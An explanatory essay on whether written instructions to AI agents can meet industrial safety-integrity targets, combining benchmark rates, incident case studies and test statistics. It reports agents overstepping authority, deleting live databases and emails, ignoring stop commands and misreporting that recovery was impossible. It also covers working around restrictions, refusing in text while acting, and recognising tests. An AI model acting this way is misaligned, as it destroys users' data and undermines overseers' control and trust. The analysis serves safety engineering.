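However, the agent did not reliably follow every instruction that could be checked by counting. It broke the length limit in 28% of replies, nearly three times the one-in-ten maximum, but left out the required ending in only 2% of sessions, well within that maximum. Neither rate is a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because both include cases where the model may have complied without the instruction. The 2%, for example, is a share of all sessions, not just those in which the model was inclined to leave out the ending.

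The closest parallel to a safety function in that trial was a pair of scripts for people who mentioned self-harm or asked to stop early. Both situations were rare, and each required a fixed response. The agent used the scripted wording in the handful of turns that needed it. That is encouraging, but with so few successes we can't tell whether the function fails once in ten demands or once in a thousand.

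### Agents with the power to do damage

A model might take more care when a broken rule has consequences. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton examined this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two tests was τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and paying refunds under a written policy. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for breaches such as unauthorised changes or skipped identity checks.

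Their compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation. A second score measures severity. For each task with a violation, they take the worst one and give it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The two combine as follows:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity weight in those tasks)

The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Severe violations occurred, but rarely.

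Neither score shows whether an agent meets the one-in-ten limit. The compliance score is not a PFD because it divides by all tasks, including those in which the agent had no occasion to break a given rule. The combined score also trades severity against frequency, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 2%. An airline might accept that trade-off, but for the tank, the tolerable frequency of a burst already accounts for its severity, and the PFD then counts every failure that could lead to one. Because averaging could similarly let good results elsewhere hide a rare catastrophe, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score.

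They also found that agents able to solve a task often failed on some runs, even with the models' randomness setting at zero where it could be controlled. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability on the airline tasks improved moderately.

A larger study gives a rate that is easier to compare with SIL 1. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there without permission. The researchers deliberately did not block the forbidden actions, but they made sure that the agent could finish each task without them.

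One study tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3.

Each task included some pressure to overstep, so these runs resemble demands more closely than the airline tasks do. The 19.2% is still not a PFD. The tasks are based on known failures, so they may be harder than everyday work. Agents also had to infer some limits from what the user had not authorised. The heater instruction has an explicit limit, which a model might well follow more reliably.

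Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). Keeping attackers out would not have solved the problem, because in matched tasks agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before completing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues did not assign agents to consult or not, so consulting may be a sign of a careful run rather than its cause.

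### Knowing the rule and applying it

An agent can read a rule and still break it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested nine models acting on behalf of simulated patients, with a written procedure on when they needed consent. The agents opened the procedure in 76% of runs, and 29% of those runs still included a breach of permission, such as booking care that the patient had not agreed to. In the runs where they did not open it, the figure was 39%. The agents chose whether to read the procedure, so reading it may not explain the whole ten-point difference.

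The 29% is nearly three times the one-in-ten limit, but it is not a PFD, because a run can call for several permissions and the failure rate per demand may be lower. The results from seven difficult cases are more worrying. In 52 runs of these cases, agents achieved everything the patient needed, yet no run passed the strict test. Each case contained one permission that almost all agents missed. The same conditions repeatedly produced the same mistake across different models, which is typical of systematic failures.

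*DEPUTYBENCH* (November 2026) tested workplace agents, including some of the newest models in these studies, in situations where an action was authorised and in others where it was not. The agents looked something up before acting in more than 99% of 6,246 runs, but they did not always wait for the information that mattered. Across all models, 32.8% of runs in the unauthorised situations caused harm before the agent had enough evidence to decide. The rate was 7.2% for GPT 6 Astra and 9.7% for another model, Sol. These two models retrieved the relevant policy before acting in 93% of runs.

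Both figures are just below one in ten. They are not PFDs, because the tasks were meant to be challenging and because the figures exclude wrong decisions that an agent made after gathering enough evidence. But such errors were rare in the best systems. When the four strongest configurations had enough evidence before acting, they decided correctly in 97% to 100% of the unauthorised cases, compared with 55% to 60% for the Doubao-Seed models.

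Much of the trouble with strong models, then, is that they act too early. Software around the model can help by fetching the relevant facts before the model can act. In the plant, the most important fact is the temperature.

### When the text does not contain the answer

The controller test by Taukoor and colleagues, the source of the earlier heater example, shows what happens when that fact is missing. Its 15 pairs of safe and unsafe cases covered a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. In 12 of the pairs, the two cases differed in only one value. For instance, "Set machine speed to 250 RPM" was acceptable only when the door was locked.

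The four models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Mistral Small 24B. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model received the command alone, then the command with the safety rules, then the command with the rules and the machine's state. It answered each case five times, and its most frequent answer counted.

When the models saw only the text and not the state, none could reliably tell paired cases apart. Mistral 7B allowed every command and Mistral Small denied every one. Other models got a few pairs right only because their answers to identical inputs varied randomly.

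A short proof explains why a better model would not have done better. Take the command "Switch the heater on", which is right to allow at 40 °C and right to deny at 92 °C. If the temperature is not in the input, the model receives exactly the same text both times. A model that always answers the same text in the same way must be wrong in one of the two cases. A model that answers partly at random allows the command with some probability q:

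- At 40 °C it is right with probability q.
- At 92 °C it is right with probability 1 − q.
- The expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1.

Every possible model gets one of the two right on average, however it chooses q.

The proof also shows a limit on how much a cautious prompt can help. At 92 °C, the model fails dangerously with probability q. To reduce q to 0.1 without a temperature reading, the model must refuse at least 90% of requests for this command, and therefore at least 90% of the safe ones. To reach the 0.002 that the heater instruction needed, it would have to refuse 99.8% of them, and the heater would almost never work.

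Three of the four models improved when the researchers supplied the state. The pairs were part of a set of 50 cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe. The numbers in the last two columns follow from the published accuracies and shares of denials.

| Model, given rules and state | Pairs correct, of 15 | Unsafe commands allowed, of 33 | Safe commands denied, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 13 | 1 | 1 |
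| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Mistral Small and Llama each allowed one unsafe command in 33 (3%), which is below the SIL 1 limit. Qwen allowed 12%, just above the limit, and Mistral 7B allowed 61%, far above it. But Llama's rate was low because it refused nearly everything, which is why the researchers scored pairs. A PFD alone would not show these refusals either, since it counts only dangerous failures.

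These percentages are not PFDs, because they come from 33 cases that the researchers chose, and every case came with complete, current and clearly labelled readings. The researchers did not test faults that can occur with a real thermometer, such as sticking or giving a reading that is out of date by the time the model answers.

A further test checked whether the models were using the values at all by swapping the two states within each pair, which reversed the right answers. The models reversed both answers correctly in 14, 11, 4 and 1 pairs, in the order of the table. Those that had succeeded before were evidently responding to the readings, although this does not show how they reasoned about them.

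### The effect of one safety instruction

Most of these studies measure how often a model follows an instruction, but not what it would have done without it. Researchers have to run the same requests with and without the instruction to tell which ones were demands, meaning cases where the instruction was needed to change the model's behavior.

Taukoor and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment. Mistral 7B translated typed commands into actions for a controller, first without a safety instruction and then with one that told it to refuse out-of-range or otherwise unsafe actions. Without the instruction, it proposed an action for 123 of the 132 hazardous commands, and these 123 are the demands.

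| Type of command | Demands | Action still proposed with the instruction | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value outside the permitted range | 30 | 7 | 23% |
| Request to bypass a protection | 83 | 63 | 76% |
| Unsupported claim of approval | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Total | 123 | 80 | 65% |

The instruction prevented about a third of the dangerous proposals, but for three other bypass requests, the model proposed an action only when the instruction was present. The model still carried out every harmless command that it had carried out without the instruction. The instruction helped, but its 65% failure rate is more than six times the SIL 1 limit.

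This is closer in form to a PFD than anything else in these studies, because the denominator is a number of demands. It still isn't a PFD, because the researchers wrote the commands themselves, tried each only once in each condition, and used one small model that has long since fallen behind the strongest ones. A current model would probably do much better. The experiment is most useful as a template, since a deployer could repeat it with the plant's own model, prompt and commands.

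The instruction worked best for values outside the permitted range, where the model had the limits in its input and the command contained the number to compare with them. The heater instruction is similar once the software supplies the temperature. A claim that a supervisor has approved something is different, because the model cannot tell from the text whether it is true.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

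When a model has tools, its reply can contain both a message to the operator and a structured command for the surrounding software, and the two may conflict. Taukoor and colleagues cite *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) as evidence that such models can refuse a request in text and still take the prohibited action.

In the plant, the assistant might write that it cannot switch the heater on at 92 °C while its reply also contains the command to do so. The software reads only the command, so the heater comes on. This could be worse than open disobedience, because an operator who has just read a refusal has no reason to check the tank.

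A test that scores only the text of replies would count that case as a success. The scores for allowing and denying machine commands have this weakness because no command reached real or simulated equipment. Zhang and colleagues avoided it by recording tool calls and comparing files before and after each run. Anyone measuring compliance with the heater instruction would likewise have to record what the model sent to the PLC, not just what it told the operator.

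## What happened where an instruction was the only safeguard?

Benchmark rules rarely protect anything of value, but in 2025 and 2026 people relied on written instructions to protect live databases and an email account from AI agents, and the agents damaged them anyway. Although the losses were mostly of data, an engineer can examine each case as a failed safety function by asking what the hazard was, what instruction was in force, what created the demand, and which other layers could have prevented or limited the loss. These safety functions should have been easy to perform, because the agent could maintain the safe state by doing nothing.

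### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days building a web app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. The app gave access to a database of business contacts, and the hazard was losing that database. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin told the agent to make no changes, an order he called a "code and action freeze". SFist (2025) reports another instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the live database during the freeze, as Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

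It is unclear why the freeze failed. The agent said it had "panicked", but a model generates such an explanation after the event, in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Lemkin's posts are more useful. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces one in which he described the agent as "constantly ignoring code freezes" even before the deletion. In a plant, an interlock that kept failing would be a reason to stop the process until someone repaired it. Lemkin had repeated warnings that the freeze did not work, but kept the agent connected to live data.

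The agent also told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. If Lemkin had given up on recovery, the agent's false statement could have made the loss permanent. An assistant in a plant could do similar harm by telling operators that a working safeguard was out of order.

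Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible", Dhaka Stream reports. An instruction can't meet that standard because it only makes an action less likely. Replit's fixes included separating databases and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe. Separation comes close to inherently safe design, the first step in the order of priority described earlier. If the agent can reach only a development copy, the safety of the live data no longer depends on whether the agent follows instructions.

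### The OpenClaw agent and the missing rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email account. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails.

It had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue believes the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, the summarising of an overlong record, and the summary apparently left out the rule about waiting.

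That explanation is plausible but not certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed one. The two possible causes need different remedies. A leftover instruction would be a conflict in the text, which Yue could fix by editing it. If compaction was to blame, the fault was in the software that selected the model's input. The model would have broken no rule still in that input, so testing its obedience with the rule present would not have revealed the problem.

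Either way, the test inbox gave false reassurance. Systematic failures occur under specific conditions, so if this fault appears only when the inbox is large, any number of successful days with a small one could not reveal it.

Yue then tried to stop the agent by sending commands from her phone, but it carried on. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* mentions several ignored commands. According to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, she had to run to the Mac mini on which the agent was working and end its processes by hand. The commands from her phone were themselves instructions, so they could work only if the agent received and followed them. Ending the processes was the one protection outside the model, and Yue reached it after much of the damage was done. Access that let the agent read emails but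 not delete them would have prevented the loss, whether or not the agent followed the rule.

### The Cursor agent and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS, founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single command that deleted the live database within nine seconds.

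It is harder to establish which instruction the agent broke. The best evidence is again its own later account, which quoted a system rule beginning "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", with an exception for explicit requests. Crane considers this consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and with PocketOS's own project rules. Read literally, the rule did not cover what the agent did, because git is a program for tracking changes to code and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Most people would see that a ban on irreversible changes to code should apply all the more to a company's database, as the agent itself argued afterwards, but a safety engineer would still record a specification fault because the written rule covered only code and left out the greater hazard.

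Nobody at PocketOS had foreseen the demand. The company had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane writes that it would never have stored the token in that file if it had known the token could also delete live data. Crane blames Railway for offering no way to restrict tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the creation process did not make that choice obvious. On either account, the token gave far more access than its purpose required.

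They also disagree about backups. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, believed the recent ones had been deleted with the volume. Rental firms had no record of bookings for customers arriving to collect cars that morning. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept backups at another site, but the deletion command had made backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered all the data. The command had removed the database and, as far as the customer could see, its backups. Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once.

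Railway had a protection that did not apply to this deletion. Deletions through its dashboard took effect only after 48 hours, during which the customer could reverse them, but deletions through its programming interface were immediate. Railway has since extended the delay to both. Crane had asked for a stricter measure, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. That step could prevent the deletion, but it would interrupt the automated scripts that customers run unattended. The delay lets those scripts continue and protects the data whether the command comes from an agent, a script or an engineer.

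Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service with a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for them to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools offers little protection while the agent can read a more powerful token from a file. The agent in this incident did its damage with a token that nobody had given it for the task.

### Anthropic's October report

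Developers also have trouble keeping their own models within limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was not freely available, and got round limits on one of its tools. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. It left out some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

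According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic classes most of these actions as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The Cursor agent's behaviour fits this description. This complicates safety design, because the restriction itself can create the demand on the safeguard. Unlike a heater after a relay cuts its power, an agent that meets an obstacle may try another route.

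In one group of cases, Claude submitted 20 visa applications to a US government website, one in May and 19 in August. The authorities had processed none when the submissions came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that this happened after practice environments failed to load. The safe response was to stop at that point. The May submission could have served as a warning, but Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

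In another case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Sending the tip may not have broken any explicit instruction, so the case is better evidence of a missing limit than of disobedience. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which prevented further harm, but nobody had installed the spam filter as a safeguard against Claude's actions.

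In response, Anthropic is changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", Fortune reports. It has also cut live web access for internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The new training may help wherever Claude runs, but by an unknown amount. Without live web access, the model can't submit a form to a real website during an internal evaluation, even if it tries.

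### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

A single incident proves that a kind of failure can happen. Engineers can then check their own designs for the same weakness, such as a rule that context compaction could delete or an access token with too many permissions. Incidents also show which layers of protection were missing, since the fixes usually add them.

These incident reports can't be used to calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD), because that requires the number of demands as well as the number of failures. When a freeze works and the database survives, nobody writes a post about it. The agent's log may not help either, because it doesn't record what the agent would have done without the instruction, whereas an interlock can log each command it blocks.

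Many failures are also missing from the record. The number of public incidents depends on three quantities:

public incidents = demands × PFD × share of failures that become public

If one failure in ten becomes public, the three incidents at Replit, Meta and PocketOS would represent 30 failures. If similar instructions had faced 300 demands, the PFD would be 30 ÷ 300 = 0.1, at the weak end of SIL 1. If they had faced 300,000, it would be 0.0001, on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. The three incidents are consistent with either result, because nobody knows the number of demands or the share of failures that became public.

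That share is probably higher for dramatic failures and for victims with an audience. Yue works on AI safety at Meta, which made the story especially newsworthy. According to Cross, the White House has now told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. If they comply, more failures will become public, but successful demands will still not be counted.

Researchers can get closer to a rate by examining every session in a sample, including the uneventful ones. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of misrepresenting success. These figures have a denominator, which news reports lack, but like most of the benchmark rates, they are not calculated per demand.

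### From lost data to a burst tank

Replit and Railway could restore what their customers had lost, but a plant cannot rely on recovery to the same extent because no backup can undo a burst tank or an operator's injury. It needs layers of protection that act before the harm or limit it as it happens, such as the relief valve. The modest losses in these incidents therefore do not show that the same failures would be tolerable near dangerous equipment. However, a chemical plant normally has interlocks and a written hazard analysis, which a startup's database may lack, and the incidents do not show that an assistant would defeat those protections.

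The ways the instructions failed could carry over more directly to the tank. Compaction could remove the line about 80 °C, as it apparently removed Yue's rule. The wording could also be too narrow. The instruction would not forbid closing a cooling valve, which could overheat the tank even if the agent never touches the heater switch.

An operator also needs time to intervene, and no one at PocketOS could have done so within nine seconds. A large tank heats slowly enough for an operator to notice, but a press or a robot arm can injure someone in less than a second. Where there is time to intervene, the stop button has to cut the power directly. If it only sends the assistant a message, the operator may end up in Yue's position.

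An agent that keeps trying after being blocked poses a further problem if it can adjust the equipment. The assistant on the spray-coating machine described earlier had tools for overwriting the controller's variables. If the tank's 80 °C limit were one of those variables, an agent could raise the limit after the interlock blocked its command, then try again. To prevent this, the plant would have to store the limit where the assistant cannot change it.

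## Can testing show that a prompt is reliable enough?

Engineers can't calculate a failure rate from incidents because nobody counts the demands, but in a test they create the demands and can count them. They could connect the assistant to a simulated tank at 92 °C, ask for heat in many different ways, and record how often the heater comes on. Working out what the result implies for the real plant is harder.

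To turn test results into a PFD, engineers need an operational profile and an oracle, which is the procedure that decides whether a given test output was a failure. Zhao combines the two in a fuller version of the earlier formula:

PFD = Σ P(x) × O(x, f(x))

P(x) is still the share of dangerous requests that are x. f(x) is the system's response to x, and O is 1 if that response is a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise. If the output is partly random, O is the average of these values over many responses. If the engineers draw test requests at random in the proportions P(x), the share of tests that fail is an estimate of the PFD.

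In many safety tests of language models, testers pick difficult or suspicious cases because they want to find faults and fix them. Zhao calls this debug testing, as opposed to acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail in use.

The number of faults that debug testing finds is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Testers who find 50 strange wordings that defeat the heater instruction may therefore learn less about its PFD than testers who find one failure on a phrase that operators use every week. However, an operational profile of ordinary requests does not describe attackers, because they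 choose their wording to cause failures.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose that the true PFD is p and that the tests are independent. The chance that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the PFD is below p need enough tests to make that chance 5% or less:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| To show a PFD below | Level reached | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
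|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Showing with 95% confidence that the heater instruction meets its PFD target of 0.002 takes 1,497 tests without a failure. The 95% means that if the PFD were 0.002 or worse, the instruction would pass all 1,497 tests at most one time in 20. The probability that the PFD is below 0.002 also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

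An estimated failure rate below the limit doesn't by itself show that a prompt is reliable enough. Zhao gives an invented example in which a customer-support model is allowed to fail seriously in at most 2.5% of conversations. The estimated rate from testing is 1.8%, but the upper 95% confidence bound is 2.9%, which is above the limit, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance.

Models respond quickly enough to make this many tests practical. At ten seconds each, 1,497 tests take just over four hours. The busy plant, with 200 dangerous requests a year, could tolerate only one failure in 200,000 requests and would need about 600,000 tests, which take about 17 hours with 100 copies of the assistant running in parallel. Collecting the same evidence from real requests would take about 3,000 years in either plant, because both tolerate one failure in 1,000 years.

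This is far more encouraging than the classic results on testing safety software, which concern much stricter targets. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight, and concluded that no method could validate such figures for complex software. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In their example of a command and control system, total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the program's mean time to failure at that point. By the 130th failure, the program was nearly four times as reliable, but total testing time had reached 70 times its new mean time to failure.

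Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the time that testing would take. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, one copy of the system would have to run for about 1.14 million years, and 10,000 copies for 114 years. But they also identified an exception, which follows from their formula:

expected test time ≈ R × K × t ÷ P

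R is the time that one test takes, K is how often the system receives an input in service, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted probability of failure. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second to 16 days at one input a month. Engineers can therefore measure reliability even against very strict targets when a system rarely has to act and is quick to test, as is the case with the heater instruction. Butler and Finelli thought this had little practical use because the real-time systems they had in mind, such as flight controls, receive inputs constantly.

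IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, and highly recommends it at SIL 4, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. For a prompt at any level up to SIL 3, the main obstacle is meeting the assumptions behind the statistical calculation, rather than running enough tests. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real demands, that the oracle (the check that decides whether each test passed) catches every failure, and that nothing changes after testing. All four assumptions are hard to meet.

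### Tests that resemble real demands

Littlewood and Strigini warned that testers cannot predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. The quiet plant's log would contain one dangerous request every two years, and even the busy plant's would contain only 200 a year. Engineers could replay harmless requests from the log with the simulated tank set to 92 °C, but operators may write differently when a batch has overheated and they are under pressure.

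Some demands will be of a kind that nobody thought to test, like the Cursor agent's use of a token from an unrelated file. Let u be the share of real demands that belong to such kinds, and b the bound that the tests support for the rest. In the worst case, the model fails on every untested kind:

PFD ≤ (1 − u) × b + u

If b is 0.002 and u is only 0.01, the bound is 0.012, which meets SIL 1 but not SIL 2. More tests of the familiar kinds reduce b but not u.

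OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the released model would misbehave. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rate after release.

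The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test setup and the live system, not to changes in what users asked. A forecast for the plant could be wrong for the same reason if the simulated PLC responded faster than the real one or never returned an error.

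Realistic simulated tools may be easier to build for a heated tank than for a software project, because a tank has far fewer variables than a codebase and engineers already know how to simulate one. In a second experiment, on coding agents, a language model made up the tools' responses. Another model then saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the matching code, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

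Replaying real requests also makes it harder for the model to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently during it. But if the assistant obeys the heater instruction more carefully when a request looks artificial, 1,497 successes in artificial tests are weak evidence of how it will behave with operators.

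### Three thousand tests worth 194

Engineers who need many tests may be tempted to write a few scenarios and have a language model reword them. Suppose they write 100 scenarios and reword each until they have 30 versions. If all 3,000 tests succeed, the earlier formula supports a PFD below about 0.1%. But a model that handles a scenario correctly in one wording will probably handle it in most of the others, so the 29 further versions add less evidence than 29 new scenarios would. Statisticians use a standard correction for samples that come in groups:

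effective number of tests = total ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of tests in each group, and r is the correlation between results in the same group. If r is 0.5, an assumed value, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to 3,000 ÷ 15.5, or about 194, independent tests. The bound on the PFD rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%, which is only SIL 1. The correction is approximate, because it describes how much an average varies, and other models of dependence give other bounds. It still shows that further rewording is of little use, because with r at 0.5, even an unlimited number of versions of 100 scenarios would be equivalent to no more than 200 independent tests. To reach the equivalent of 1,497 independent tests, the engineers would need about 774 scenarios in 30 versions each, or 1,497 scenarios tested once each.

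Tests can include similar requests, because a random sample should repeat "heater on" often if operators type it half the time. Tests provide less evidence when only 100 scenarios are chosen to represent everything operators might ask. Starting each test in a fresh session also helps, because earlier answers then cannot influence later ones.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) show that unreliable software can produce a long run of successes when test results are correlated. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that the software fails a test and the probability that it fails a test right after failing another. The tests are independent if the two are equal, but results come in runs if the second is higher. A long run of successes may then occur because the tests were all easy or because the oracle is missing failures.

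In their example, an assessor is 75% confident before testing that a system's PFD is at most 10⁻⁵, and wants to show that it meets the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁴. If the assessor has any doubt about this kind of independence, confidence rises at first as successes accumulate but eventually falls, because the suspicion that something is wrong with the tests comes to outweigh the evidence that the software is good.

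This is the worst case across all the beliefs an assessor might reasonably hold, so it doesn't show that long clean runs are usually misleading. Engineers can also reduce the doubt by checking how varied the tests are and whether the oracle works. The decline doesn't occur if the assessor has grounds for thinking that the software may contain no faults. There could plausibly be such grounds for a few lines of PLC code that compare a temperature with 80 °C. The same belief seems hard to justify for a language model, and Salako and Zhao rule it out for self-driving cars because the cars rely on machine learning.

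### Failures that the oracle misses

It is unusually easy to check whether the assistant followed the heater instruction. A program can read the log and flag every command that switches the heater on while the tank is above 80 °C, provided it checks the commands that reached the PLC and not just the assistant's written reply.

For many other instructions, a person or another language model has to judge the output, and both make mistakes. If the oracle misses a share m of the failures at random, the tests record failures at a rate of only p × (1 − m). A clean run then supports a weaker bound:

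true bound = apparent bound ÷ (1 − m)

With an oracle that misses half of all failures, 1,497 clean tests show a PFD below 0.004 instead of 0.002. Engineers can compensate by doubling the number of tests, as long as they know the miss rate m. They can estimate m by giving the oracle known failures and counting how many it misses.

More tests do not help if the oracle always misses the same kind of failure. A program that checks only heater commands would pass every test in which the assistant overheats the tank by closing a cooling valve. Several model judges may not help either because, as Zhao points out, their agreement cannot reveal a bias they share. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade replies from other models in the same series. They validated these graders first, but some kinds of deception were detectable mainly from the model's written reasoning, which companies usually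 do not show to outsiders.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

If you test each dangerous request only once, a model that refuses a request 98 times out of 100 will probably pass the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured the probability that each request would produce the unwanted output, and then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tried more requests.

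Researchers have found that if p is the highest failure probability among n requests, −ln(p) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests to the assistant has a 0.1% chance of switching the heater on, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln(p) falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third. If the pattern continues, it falls to 3.07 for 10,000 requests (a failure probability of about 4.6%) and 2.05 for 100,000 (about 13%). The engineers could therefore predict failures even if the heater never came on during testing.

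Jones and colleagues tested the method mostly on attempts to get dangerous chemical and biological information from older Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is accurate enough to help decide whether to investigate further, but each SIL spans a factor of ten, so an error of that size can move the result by a whole level. The method also assumes that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, so it helps with rare failures but not with unknown kinds of demand.

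Engineers can also use importance sampling, which means testing the requests most likely to cause failures more heavily and then adjusting the estimate for the extra tests. In the earlier example, vague requests such as "get this batch back on schedule" might be 1% of dangerous requests. If the engineers make them 50% of the tests, each failure on a vague request counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure in the estimate.

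Sampling where failures are likely works best when failures are concentrated, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that they often are. They gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems, changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By learning where failures were common and sampling there, they reached the same precision with up to 156 times fewer queries. They could also distinguish between models that all scored above 99.9% on the same problem but differed in failure rate by a factor of up to 2.4.

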